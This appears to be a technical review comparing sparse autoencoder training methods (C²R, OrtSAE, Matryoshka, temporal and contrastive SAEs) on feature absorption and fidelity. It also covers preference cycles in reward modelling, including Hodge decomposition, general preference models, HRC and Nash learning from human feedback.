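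Jin and colleagues describe C²R as having the lowest absorption on both 8B models, but in their figures for Llama-3-8B, Matryoshka's is lower. The effect on fidelity also varies. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka matched C²R, and both scored above BatchTopK. On Qwen3-8B, C²R lost nearly as much fidelity as Matryoshka (0.9874 and 0.9870, against 0.9889 for BatchTopK) to reduce absorption that was already close to zero.

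In other experiments, nested training more clearly reduced the variance explained. With 40 active latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka had an absorption rate of 0.05 and explained 70% of the variance, compared with 0.49 and 72% for BatchTopK. With 70 active latents on Llama-3-8B, Korznikov and colleagues found that BatchTopK explained 76.9% of the variance with an absorption rate of 0.148, OrtSAE 76.2% with 0.070, and Matryoshka 72.2% with 0.022. Bussmann and colleagues found that explaining less variance did little harm to the language model's predictions when many latents were active.

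Matryoshka also did best when researchers used latents to change a model's behaviour. In one SAEBench test, researchers switch off latents to remove a misleading cue, such as gender in a profession classifier. Matryoshka scored 0.117, C²R 0.105, OrtSAE 0.086 and BatchTopK 0.035. Developers have adopted nested training in large releases. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, which cover Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, use a Matryoshka loss.

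C²R is based on Jin and colleagues' claim that the lack of consistency across examples is the root cause of splitting and absorption. These results complicate that claim. The method with the least absorption in most settings adds only terms computed on single examples, and OrtSAE's penalty uses no examples. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, OrtSAE achieved about 87% of C²R's reduction in absorption, which leaves little of the reduction to attribute to the batch norms. On Llama-3-8B it achieved only 46%, so the norms may matter more there, though a stronger OrtSAE penalty might close part of that gap.

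Adding C²R to other designs helped in every case tested. It lowered absorption from 0.268 to 0.075 with TopK, from 0.061 to 0.052 with OrtSAE, and from 0.141 to 0.085 with an SAE that allows negative strengths.

Ablations show why the penalty has to be selective. When Jin and colleagues applied it to all pairs instead of only nearest neighbours, absorption fell to 0.026, but fidelity dropped to 0.944 and the mean cosine rose to 0.57. Without the cosine gate, fidelity dropped to 0.844. In both cases the penalty also acted on latents for unrelated concepts.

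None of these comparisons tests whether the same latents reappear when the seed changes. The narrow intervals over five seeds show that the scores are repeatable, but dictionaries with different latents could produce similar scores. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training does not guarantee the same features across runs either.

### Computing and tuning costs

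Finding every latent's nearest neighbour among 65,536 directions requires about 2.1 billion comparisons, and the directions change at every step. Korznikov and colleagues cut the comparisons by a factor of eight by randomly dividing the latents into eight chunks of 8,192 and searching only within each chunk. They also tried computing the penalty only at every fifth step, with five times the weight, and found similar results. Jin and colleagues use both shortcuts for C²R.

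A given pair of latents lands in the same chunk one time in eight, so training compares it about once every 40 steps, or roughly 6,000 times over 500 million tokens in batches of 2,048. If the chunk size stays fixed, the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the dictionary size, but training compares each pair less often. In a dictionary of 16 million latents, such as the one OpenAI trained on GPT-4 activations, the same schedule would compare a given pair only about two dozen times. OrtSAE already worked slightly less well with smaller chunks, with absorption rising from about 0.15 with 4 chunks to 0.20 with 64.

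Korznikov and colleagues measured training times of 325 minutes for BatchTopK, 361 for OrtSAE with both shortcuts and eight chunks, and 373 for Matryoshka. Relative to BatchTopK, the overhead was 11% for OrtSAE and 15% for Matryoshka, although Bussmann and colleagues reported about 50% for their own five nested dictionaries. Jin and colleagues describe C²R's overhead as slightly higher than OrtSAE's.

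Choosing the strength of the penalty can cost more than applying it. Jin and colleagues trained SAEs at five strengths:

| Strength | Absorption | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.193 | 0.9629 |
| 0.5 | 0.173 | 0.9638 |
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.9633 |
| 5 | 0.059 | 0.9629 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.9521 |

They chose a penalty strength of 5, the highest that did not reduce fidelity. The best strength may differ for another model, and the small loss on Qwen3-8B could be a sign of this. The right value also depends on the batch size, because the norms in the formula grow with the square root of the number of tokens. A new sweep of five strengths takes five training runs, while the penalty itself adds roughly a tenth of one run.

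### Distinct features with similar directions

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar. The sum of two norms in the formula stays the same whichever tokens each latent fires on, although the paper describes C²R as penalizing latents that are active together. For example, latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" might never fire on the same token but have a cosine of 0.7 because both represent weekdays. Their gate would be 0.49, the same as for a general latent and a specific one that has absorbed part of it, so training would push both pairs apart.

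OrtSAE has the same problem, and its penalty doesn't weaken for rarely used latents. This may be one reason 4.6% of its latents were dead in Jin and colleagues' experiments, compared with 0.9% for C²R and 0.06% for BatchTopK. A low share of dead latents is only partly reassuring, because a latent can keep firing after the penalty has turned it away from the feature it should represent. In Gemma-2-2B, C²R reduced the average cosine similarity between nearest neighbours from 0.33 to 0.10. Some of that similarity came from redundancy, but if the model represents related concepts with similar directions, a dictionary of nearly orthogonal latents misrepresents how those concepts are related.

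## Contrastive objectives for learned features

C²R and OrtSAE push similar latents apart without using any information about which inputs should have similar representations. A contrastive objective requires this information, in the form of paired examples, and trains a model to represent each example more like its partner than like the rest of the batch.

### How InfoNCE compares examples

InfoNCE is the most common contrastive objective. Take a batch of $N$ pairs, such as two crops of the same photograph. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the representations of the first member of pair $i$ and the second member of pair $j$. The loss for pair $i$ is

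$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}.$$

The numerator contains the positive, the example's own partner. The denominator also includes the negatives, the second members of the other $N-1$ pairs. The fraction acts as a predicted probability, so $\ell_i$ is the log loss for picking the right partner out of the batch.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the most similar negatives affect the loss. Suppose an example has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each of three negatives. At $\tau = 0.1$, its loss is 0.001. Replacing one negative with an example that has a similarity of 0.8 raises the loss to 0.31, although neither the example nor its partner has changed. The gradient also pushes the new negative away about 1,100 times as hard as each of the other two. At $\tau = 1$, the same replacement raises the loss from 0.85 to 1.03, and the gradient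 pushes the new negative away about twice as hard as each of the others.

### Why agreement alone can collapse

A simpler objective would penalize only the squared distance between partners, $\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2$, where $f$ is the model that produces the representations. A model can bring this penalty to zero by giving the same output for every input, a failure called collapse. Under InfoNCE, a collapsed model scores the partner and the negatives equally, so its loss is $\log N$, or 5.5 for a batch of $N = 256$.

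Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, describe what the loss rewards instead. They consider representations of length one and let the number of negatives $M$ grow. After subtracting $\log M$, the loss approaches

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[f(x)^\top f(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\big[e^{f(x^-)^\top f(x)/\tau}\big]\Big].$$

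The left-hand term is lowest when partners have identical representations (perfect alignment), and the right-hand term is lowest when representations spread evenly over the sphere (perfect uniformity), provided the model can achieve this. For representations on a circle with $\tau = 1$, the terms sum to 0 for a collapsed model and about −0.76 for a perfectly aligned and uniform one. Wang and Isola also trained models directly on separate measures of alignment and uniformity, and these models performed as well as or better than those trained with the contrastive loss.

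Uniformity is a poor fit for SAEs because latent strengths are usually zero or positive. The cosine similarity between two such codes lies between 0 and 1, so the codes can't spread over the whole sphere. An SAE is also less prone to collapse than a free-standing encoder, because a constant code would reconstruct activations badly.

### Temporal SAEs

In a sentence about photosynthesis, a latent for plant biology should stay active across many tokens, whereas a latent for capitalized words should fire on only a few. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to choose contrastive pairs. It assigns 20% of the latents to a high-level group and the rest to a low-level group. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the high-level latents must reconstruct each activation on their own, and all the latents must reconstruct it together.

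The contrastive loss applies only to the high-level group. Each pair consists of a token and the token before it, and a batch mixes pairs from many texts. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the high-level code of the current token in pair $i$ and that of the previous token in pair $j$, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}.$$

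The left-hand sum is the loss for identifying each token's predecessor in the batch, and the right-hand sum is the loss for identifying its successor. The formula has no temperature, which is equivalent to $\tau = 1$. Since similarities lie between 0 and 1, even a perfect code lowers each sum by less than 1 compared with a collapsed code, however large the batch.

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents, 20 of them active on average, on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They measured smoothness by taking each active latent's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's activation. Lower values mean smoother latents.

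| Model | SAE | Variance explained | Smoothness, high-level | Smoothness, low-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Temporal | 94% | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-160M | Matryoshka | 95% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Temporal | 75% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 75% | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The high-level latents became smoother, and reconstruction remained almost as good. But average smoothness across both groups barely changed (0.13 against 0.14 on Gemma-2-2B), so the loss mainly sorted latents into the two groups.

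The team then trained classifiers on the latents to predict the subject of an exam question, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did clearly better than Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on the subject and the question, and about as well on the part of speech. Temporal SAEs were also better for steering, where researchers strengthen a latent to change what the model writes. Strengthening Matryoshka latents too much often made the model repeat tokens.

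Ablations on Pythia-160M show how much the negatives and the choice of pairs matter. The table gives changes relative to the standard Temporal SAE. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points and are for classifiers that use five latents.

| Change | Subject | Question | Part of speech | Smoothness, high-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, no negatives | −7 | −10 | +1 | +0.07 |
| Partner drawn from further back | −2 | +11 | −10 | 0.00 |
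| Half of the latents high-level | +2 | +9 | −8 | 0.00 |

Removing the negatives did not cause collapse, and the variance explained rose by one point. But the high-level latents became less smooth than those of the Matryoshka SAE, so directly penalising differences between neighbours did not achieve the agreement that the penalty rewards.

### A retraining with a different outcome

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik retrained Temporal SAEs on the same layers with the same number of latents in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). On Gemma-2-2B, they got the same smoothness as Bhalla and colleagues, 0.10 for the high-level group and 0.15 for the low-level group. On Pythia-160M, the order reversed, with 0.18 for the high-level group and 0.11 for the low-level one. They also measured how long the model's activations stay aligned with a latent's direction after it fires, but this did not clearly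 separate the two groups. Luo and colleagues were testing a rival method, but the reversal suggests that the division into groups depends on details of training.

Their own method has no pairs or negatives. Each latent keeps a state $m$, which token $t$ updates to

$$m_t = a_t + \lambda\,(m_{t-1} - a_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is the latent's strength on that token, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1, learned for each latent from reconstruction alone. The closer $\lambda$ is to 1, the more slowly the state changes. The slowest 1% of latents had smoothness values of 0.05 on Pythia-160M and 0.03 on Gemma-2-2B. These figures are not directly comparable with those for Temporal SAEs, because the state is a running average, which is smooth by construction.

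Luo and colleagues also tested the slow states for monitoring. They trained a classifier to detect malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads, then applied it up to 350 tokens later. Ordinary SAE latents worked well at first, but their accuracy later fell towards chance, while the slow states kept a clearer signal.

### Contrastive training on video

Video can also supply pairs, because the same part of the picture often looks similar from one frame to the next. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations from DINOv2, an image model, as it processed 10,000 short clips of people handling objects. They measured coherence as the correlation between a latent's strengths in consecutive frames. Coherence was 0.435 for the raw activations but 0.277 for a TopK SAE, because small changes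 in the picture can change which latents make the top $k$.

The main variant pairs each patch with the patch at the same position in the next frame and uses InfoNCE with a temperature. Another variant pairs neighbouring patches in reading order, mostly within one frame. "Nested" means that a fifth of the latents must also reconstruct the activation on their own. Action accuracy is the share of clips for which a linear classifier predicts the right action.

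| SAE | Variance explained | Coherence between frames | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 45% | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| Pairs across frames | 32% | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| Pairs in reading order | 42% | 0.306 | 18.3% |
| Pairs across frames, nested | 33% | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| The same, tuned for coherence | 28% | 0.462 | 20.0% |

Unlike in the text experiments, greater coherence here came with much worse reconstruction. Raising the contrastive weight increased coherence but further reduced the variance explained. The batches may account for part of this reduction, since the variants with pairs across frames trained on eight whole clips at a time instead of 4,096 shuffled patches. The gains in accuracy are small but larger than the variation between seeds, which was at most 0.3 points. Smoothing the TopK latents after training did not work as a substitute, because it cut accuracy to about 7–8%.

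Contrastive training concentrated information in fewer latents. Setting the ten most important latents to zero cut accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9% with contrastive training on pairs across frames, but only from 19.1% to 18.1% with TopK. This concentration makes the important latents easier to find, but a classifier that uses them depends heavily on a few units.

### When the pairing is wrong

Pairing across frames relies on the camera staying still. On Kinetics-400, a dataset with more camera movement, a standard SAE reduced action accuracy from 33.3% to 28.3%, and contrastive training raised it only to 30.5%. Dokme and Vishwanath suspect that movement made many of the pairs wrong.

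The choice of pairs may also explain an earlier failure. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) used SAEs to find which of GPT-2's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, take part in a task. They compared sentences that required the task with near-copies that did not, and looked for heads whose SAE codes appeared only on the task sentences. In one experiment, they added a loss that pushed the codes of the two kinds of sentence apart and pulled codes of the same kind together. Over ten runs on one task, with the loss at different strengths, adding it appeared to make the method worse at identifying heads.

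A likely reason is that the loss applied to every head, while only 26 belonged to the known circuit for that task. It therefore encouraged distinctive codes on heads that functioned the same way in both kinds of sentence. The result is weak evidence about Temporal SAEs, because the loss penalized average cosine similarity instead of using InfoNCE, and the SAEs were trained on only ten sentences.

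InfoNCE also treats every other example in the batch as unrelated, which is often false. If 2% of a corpus is about biology, a batch of 1,024 pairs contains about 20 other biology pairs for each biology token, and the loss penalises similarity to all of them. These false negatives favour latents that identify a particular document over latents that represent its subject, and their number grows in proportion to batch size.

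*Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) uses labels to reduce this problem in a contrastive SAE that helps make a language model forget chosen information. Each token takes the concept label of its source text. All other tokens in the batch with that label are positives, and negatives must have a different label. This requires labelled data and introduces new errors, because "the" in a text about one concept becomes a negative for "the" in a text about another.

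### Averaging over turns and chunks

A more basic objection is that many useful latents are not smooth. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, report that latents for high-level concepts often fire at scattered positions in a text. Rewarding agreement between neighbouring tokens would discourage such latents even when they represent the text correctly.

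An alternative to a contrastive objective is to average a model's activations over a whole conversation turn and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the average. Each turn then has a single code, so there are no neighbouring codes to reconcile and the loss needs no negative examples. Averaging mostly cancels out details that vary from token to token and keeps properties of the whole turn.

Der and colleagues tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, the model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had active latents for incorrect answers to number puzzles, while the per-token SAE had latents only for digits and numerical reasoning. A judge model compared lists of latent descriptions and rated the turn-averaged list more complete 88% of the time. But when the judge used a list to pick the right text out of ten, it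 was correct 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% with the best per-token list.

Averaging also discards where each concept occurs. When the turn-averaged SAE was applied to single tokens, its squared error was 1.8 times that of always predicting zero. The loss of detail can be worthwhile for long conversations. A graph of how latents influence one another across four layers would start with about 5,000 nodes for a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens, compared with 128,000 for a per-token SAE.

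*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) separates the effect of averaging from the effect of pairing. It divides documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. Its Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs a chunk's average activation, while its Cross-Chunk SAE uses one chunk to predict the average activation of the next or previous one. The language model processes the two chunks separately, so the SAE can predict only what they have in common, such as their subject.

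Cross-Chunk uses pairs but no negatives, and it avoids collapse because its target is a fixed activation from the language model. Collapse is a risk when training can change both sides of a pair, because the easiest way to make them agree is to make both constant.

On Qwen3.5-9B-Base, Wang and colleagues compared these SAEs with Temporal and BatchTopK SAEs trained on the same billion tokens. In a search for passages from the same document that shared few words, Cross-Chunk placed the right passage in the top five results 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the Temporal SAE. Mean-Chunk was best at detecting when a model abandons one line of reasoning for another. With cue words such as "wait" removed, it found 66% of cases, while both token-level SAEs found fewer than 5%. Both tests concern whole passages, which favours SAEs trained on passages.

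### Batch size and computing costs

Contrastive training often needs large batches because the most informative negatives can be rare. If one example in 1,000 is a close match for a given example, a batch of 256 contains at least one such negative about 23% of the time, and a batch of 4,096 about 98% of the time. At a low temperature, these rare negatives dominate the loss. Wang and Isola show that the gap between the loss with $M$ negatives and its limit as $M$ grows shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, so halving the gap takes about four times as many negatives. Some image models use 65,536 negatives.

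*Provable Stochastic Optimization for Global Contrastive Learning* (2022) reduces this dependence with SogCLR, a method that keeps a running estimate of each example's denominator from earlier batches. With a batch size of 256 and two common additions to the training procedure, SogCLR reached 72.5% accuracy on the ImageNet image-classification benchmark. SiMo, another method for small batches, reached 72.1%.

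Temporal SAEs are probably less sensitive to batch size. Their loss does not use a lower temperature, so the most similar negative can count at most $e \approx 2.7$ times as much as the least similar one, and no rare example can dominate. Bhalla and colleagues suggest, but did not test, replacing the loss with a linear approximation, which amounts to the average similarity of all pairings in the batch minus the average similarity of true partners.

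Training on pairs also takes more memory and time. A Temporal SAE has to load the previous token's activation along with each token, so fewer tokens fit in a batch. For video, using pairs across frames increased the training time from about 30 to 60 minutes.

### Effects on absorption and seed dependence

A contrastive loss that rewards agreement between neighbouring tokens should discourage some kinds of absorption. Suppose a general biology latent has strength 1 on two neighbouring tokens, and one of them, "photosynthesis", also activates its own latent with strength 0.5. If both latents belong to the high-level group, the two codes have a cosine similarity of 0.89. If the "photosynthesis" latent fully absorbs the biology latent, the codes share no active latent and the similarity falls to 0, which raises the contrastive loss.

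A word's neighbours usually don't share its first letter, and nothing in the contrastive loss pairs "short" with "snake". A "starts with S" latent would also make the codes of neighbouring words less alike, so training should move it to the low-level group, where the loss does not apply.

Bhalla and colleagues ran the SAEBench absorption test, which uses first letters, and found no improvement. The mean score was 0.24 for the Temporal SAE and 0.22 for the Matryoshka SAE, each with a spread of 0.16. They describe the Temporal SAE as having fewer split latents, but they report slightly more (2.19 per letter, against 1.96). A test with topics instead of letters would be a fairer check of what the contrastive loss can prevent.

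Pairing could sometimes reduce seed dependence. In the earlier example of four latents in a plane, every rotation reconstructed the activations equally well. Suppose the east–west position stays the same between neighbouring tokens while the north–south position changes at random. Latents that point east and west then have the same strengths on both tokens, but rotated latents do not, so the contrastive loss is lowest for one rotation. If positions change equally in all directions, every rotation remains equally good.

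This benefit would apply only to the high-level fifth of the dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents which fail to reappear mostly respond to spelling, and such latents are more likely to end up in the low-level group.

Neither team that trained contrastive SAEs on text or video checked whether individual latents reappear across seeds. Dokme and Vishwanath trained each video SAE with three seeds but compared only the scores, which were nearly identical.

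## Preference cycles and scalar reward models

A reward model gives each response a single score, so it cannot produce a preference cycle among a fixed set of responses to one prompt, however poorly it is trained. This form of consistency comes from the model's design, whereas sparse autoencoders need changes to their training before their latents agree across inputs. Averaging the scores of several reward models also prevents cycles, but a majority vote among them can produce one.

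Cycles come from elsewhere. Human votes can contain them, and so can the outputs of models that take two responses as input and assess each pair separately. (Judge models often work this way, and three of them had cycle rates between 4.7% and 15.3% on *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers.)

### How consistent people produce a cyclic majority

Suppose three annotators rank three responses to the same prompt:

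| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Annotator 1 ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, annotator 2 ranks them B, C, A, and annotator 3 ranks them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, by two votes to one each time. This is a Condorcet cycle. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) points out that one person who uses several criteria can face the same problem. For example, the three rankings could be one person's rankings by accuracy, clarity and brevity, with the person choosing whichever response is better on two of the three.

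If one annotator ranks all the responses to a prompt, the comparisons from that ranking can't form a cycle. Cycles can appear when developers pool several people's votes or when annotators compare pairs separately.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, scores that agree with every majority preference exist if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also show that checking groups of three is enough. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

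This condition concerns only which response wins each comparison. The Bradley–Terry model must also match the margins, so the log-odds must sum to zero around every cycle.

### Splitting votes into a ranking and a cycle

Jiang and colleagues separate the ranking part of the votes from the cyclic part with a Hodge decomposition, a method from geometry that they adapted to rankings. It finds the scores whose differences best fit the observed log-odds by least squares. These differences are the ranking part, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

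Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time, with all three pairs equally common. The log-odds sum to 2.10 around the cycle. With three responses, the decomposition assigns a third of this sum to each pair as the cyclic part:

| Comparison | Win rate | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 0.847 | 0.147 | 0.700 |
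| B over C | 70% | 0.847 | 0.147 | 0.700 |
| C over A | 60% | 0.405 | −0.295 | 0.700 |

The ranking part corresponds to scores of 0.147 for A, 0 for B and −0.147 for C. These scores predict that A beats C about 57% of the time, but A wins 40% of the time. They also predict that A beats B only 54% of the time. The ranking and cyclic parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the total squared size, and the cyclic part accounts for 92% of it.

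Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss gives almost the same scores: 0.134, 0 and −0.134. The small difference comes from matching win rates instead of log-odds. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa warn in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) that a Bradley–Terry fit to win-or-lose data may not isolate the ranking part, so its scores can mix real hierarchy with effects of the cycle.

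A large cyclic part doesn't always produce a cycle. In the earlier example, where A beat B and C 60% of the time and B beat C 88% of the time, the log-odds sum to about 2.0 around the cycle, nearly as much as in the table's example, but the majorities still rank A first, B second and C third. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, work out a simple case. If the ranking part puts A above B and B above C by the same distance $a$, and the cyclic part is $c$ on each pair, then the log-odds of A over C are $2a - c$, so the majorities form a cycle only when $c > 2a$. In the table's example, $c$ is 0.700, well above $2a = 0.294$.

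With more responses, the cyclic part can be local, appearing within groups of three responses, or global, appearing only around longer loops. A global part can arise, for example, when people compare A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, but never A with C or B with D. If people have compared every pair, the global part is zero.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate local inconsistency with food. People might not agree on a ranking of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or of caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly everyone might prefer the second group to the first. A ranking would then be reliable for items far apart and unreliable for items close together. The size of the cyclic part indicates how far to trust the ranking. Computing it takes only a linear least-squares fit, whereas finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes is NP-hard.

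### What the scalar fit rewards

When votes conflict, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the average rate at which a response beats a randomly drawn alternative (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). This result assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each response any score.

At the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted average win rate equals its observed one. Raising a response's score raises its predicted win rate against every alternative, so a response with a higher average win rate always has a higher score. In the cyclic example, the average win rates are 55% for A, 50% for B and 45% for C, so the scores rank them A, B, C.

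This average depends on which alternatives are in the data. Suppose the model that generates the responses produces a paraphrase of C that people treat exactly like C. A now faces two opponents that usually beat it, while B faces two that it usually beats. A's average against the other three responses falls to 50% and B's rises to 57%, so B moves into first place even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. If the votes followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the paraphrase would not affect the scores. Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates are common in language-model outputs because sampling often gives the same answer in several wordings.

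Some developers replace the split of votes on each pair of responses with a single label for the majority's choice. The fitted reward model then ranks responses by the number of pairs in which the majority prefers them. In a three-way cycle, the majority prefers each response in one pair, so all three get the same score.

Reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour. If training pushes hard enough towards the highest score, the language model in the example will always answer with A, although 60% of people prefer C.

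### Preference models that can represent cycles

The most direct way to represent a cycle is to train a model that reads both responses and predicts which one people prefer. Such a model can judge each pair independently, but comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 calls. Its answer may also depend on the order of the two responses, and trying both orders raises the total to 9,900 calls.

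Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with a general preference model. It processes each response once, as a reward model does, but outputs a short list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version, response $i$ has two numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and the log-odds that it beats response $j$ are

$$s(i \succ j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j.$$

Swapping $i$ and $j$ reverses the sign (skew symmetry), so the order of the responses cannot affect the verdict. If every $b$ equals 1, the formula reduces to $a_i - a_j$, the Bradley–Terry model.

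If the two numbers are instead the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius one, the log-odds equal the sine of the angle from $i$ to $j$. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart then form a cycle in which each beats the next about 70% of the time. With a longer list of numbers per response, the log-odds are a sum of several such terms, and a long enough list can represent any set of pairwise preferences. Comparing every pair among 100 responses still takes only 100 passes through the language model, plus a little arithmetic for each pair.

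To test this, Zhang and colleagues built cyclic datasets from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses rated for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three responses where, for example, A beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness and C beat A on honesty, and used these results as the preferences. Each of the four datasets had 216 to 363 examples. The general preference model reached 100% accuracy on all of them, compared with 50% to 63% for a Bradley–Terry model.

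A scalar model can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so its accuracy can't exceed 67%. The paper likens the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing, although three of the four were within about five points of that limit. The team selected examples that contain cycles, so the test shows that the new model can learn them but doesn't measure how common they are.

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the general preference model raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a language model of 2 billion parameters, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with one of 8 billion. These figures use the best of four list lengths for each language model. Each test item is a single pair of responses, so a scalar model could in principle get every item right, and the higher accuracy doesn't show that representing cycles helps.

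The general preference model gave mixed results when used to train other language models. Zhang and colleagues compared it with Bradley–Terry reward models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After the final round of training, the general preference model gave a higher win rate in all four settings, but a lower one when win rates were corrected for answer length. In one setting, the average answer grew to 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 for the Bradley–Terry version.

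### Separating the ranking from the cycle inside the model

A general preference model has to represent hierarchy and cycles with the same numbers, which can cause conflicts. With two numbers per response, each response is a point on a circle and beats everything in the half-circle ahead of it. Three responses in a cycle are spread around the circle and can't all lie within one half, so no fourth response can beat all three. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. Longer lists of numbers can represent some of these cases, but no fixed length is enough for every cycle.

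Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model adds an ordinary score:

$$s(i \succ j) = r_i - r_j + \text{cyclic term}(i, j).$$

The cyclic term has the same form as in the general preference model. Because its size is limited, a response with a large enough score $r$ beats all the others, even if they form cycles. HRC still needs only one pass per response.

Huang and colleagues tested this with artificial preferences built from UltraFeedback, in which three responses formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. Models first learned which response was best, bringing accuracy to about 75%, and then learned the cycle. HRC learned the best response sooner than a general preference model with four numbers and ended with higher accuracy. With only two numbers, the general preference model failed to learn the cycle.

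They then trained each type of model on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs and tested it on RewardBench 2, where the model picks the best of four responses in most categories. The table shows average accuracy for the better of the two sizes tested, where there was more than one:

| Preference model | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General preference model | 56.4% | 70.1% |
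| HRC | 57.6% | 71.0% |

Most of the general preference model's large advantage on the original RewardBench is gone. HRC leads by 1.23 points on the smaller language model and 0.85 on the larger one. Choices unrelated to cycles had effects of similar size. For example, removing a constraint on the length of the cyclic vectors raised one Llama version from 70.7% to 71.3%, above the best standard HRC result.

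Huang and colleagues also cite HRC's results on questions with several equally good answers as evidence that it handles complex preferences. Scores in this category move in steps of 0.98 points, which implies about 102 questions. HRC's lead over the best alternative is therefore one question for each language model.

The two parts were also not fully separated. In theory, the cyclic vectors average to zero across responses, so the cyclic term favours no response overall. In one trained model the average was about (0.13, −0.51), so the cyclic term also contributed to the ranking.

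A language model trained with the full HRC method won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts graded by a judge model, against 40.9% with a Bradley–Terry reward model and 42.1% with a general preference model. But the training schedule strengthened the ranking part and weakened the cyclic part in all three rounds. Its formula gives the ranking part weights of 2, 1.71 and 1.58, and the cyclic part weights of 0, 0.29 and 0.42. The result is therefore weak evidence that preserving cycles caused the improvement.

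### Nash learning from human feedback

A model that represents cycles has no highest-scoring response to train towards, so training needs another goal. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. A policy here is a language model seen as a set of probabilities for its possible responses. If $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that people prefer a response from policy $\pi$ to one from policy $\pi'$, the goal is

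$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who picks each move a third of the time cannot lose on average.

In the cyclic example, the equilibrium policy answers with A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. It wins half the time whatever response an opponent gives. Against C, it wins 40% of the time with A, 70% with B and 50% with C, for a weighted average of 50%. A policy that always answers with A loses to C 60% of the time. The equilibrium gives C as much probability as A, even though C has the lowest Bradley–Terry score.

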